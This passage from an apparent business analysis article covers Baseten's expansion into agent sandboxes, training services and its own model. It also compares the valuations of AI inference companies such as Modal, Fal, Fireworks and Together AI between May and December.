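Sandboxes suit Baseten because its customers build agents. Sacra describes Baseten's version, then still in private preview, as a separate environment for each user or project, in which an agent can run commands and work with files. Baseten had also bought Blaxel, a startup that builds infrastructure for agents, and the acquisition presumably helped.

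Sandboxes brought in more than a third of Modal's revenue in May, so there is clearly a market, but it is crowded. Modal, Fireworks and RunPod are moving into it from inference, according to Sacra, and specialists such as E2B and Daytona entered earlier. Sandboxes are also easier to copy than a fast inference system. Their main value to Baseten may be that customers who run an agent's model and code in one place have more to move if they leave.

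Cursor built its own simulated workspaces and trainer for Composer 2. With Loops, Baseten can offer all the main parts of a training run like that one, so a company without Cursor's engineers could, in principle, get the workspaces, the training and the inference from Baseten. This would tie the company more closely to one supplier, although Baseten's service includes the right to take a tuned model elsewhere.

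Having its own model is a bigger change for Baseten, which has made its money by running other companies' models. With joey-1, it can sell something besides access to models that any competitor can download. It also has to pay to keep the model up to date, in a market where good open-weight models appear every few months.

Baseten is also looking for new ways to reach customers. Benchling, which makes software for biotech researchers, sells a product called Benchling Inference that runs on Baseten's infrastructure. Its users may never deal with Baseten directly. This saves Baseten the cost of selling to each laboratory, but Benchling keeps the customer relationship, as Microsoft does with Fireworks' service on Azure.

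Srivastava also plans to buy data centre capacity and eventually list the company on a stock exchange, according to Faisal. Until now Baseten has leased its chips. At the $5.10 an hour that its suppliers proposed in May, Baseten could rent about 67,000 B200 chips for a year with the whole $3 billion. Owning capacity would save it the cloud companies' profit on each chip, but it would bear the loss if rents fell. A listing would require Baseten to publish audited revenue and margins, which would settle several of the arguments about its price.

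### Investors raise the price of most rivals too

Faisal notes that two other inference companies, Modal and Fal, had also closed large funding rounds in recent months, and their reported valuations had reached $15.75 billion and $16 billion, respectively.

| Company | Valuation in late May | Latest valuation by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Baseten | $11 billion, in talks | $26 billion and $30 billion |
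| Fireworks | $15 billion, in talks | $17.5 billion in July; $30–40 billion in talks |
| Fal | $8 billion, in talks | $16 billion |
| Modal | $4.65 billion | $15.75 billion |
| Together AI | $7.5 billion before new money | $8.3 billion including new money |

Modal's valuation rose the most, to 3.4 times its May level. To keep its May valuation multiple of about 15.5, it would need just over $1 billion of annualised revenue, compared with $300 million in the spring. Fal would need $800 million, twice what it had in March, to keep its multiple of 20. Without current revenue figures, it isn't possible to tell how much of either company's increase came from revenue growth and how much from investors' enthusiasm.

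General enthusiasm for AI companies probably played some part. On the day Baseten announced its round, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion. But investors still distinguished between inference companies. Together AI's valuation of $8.3 billion was only about eight times its February revenue of $1 billion. It had the highest revenue of the five in the spring but the lowest valuation by December.
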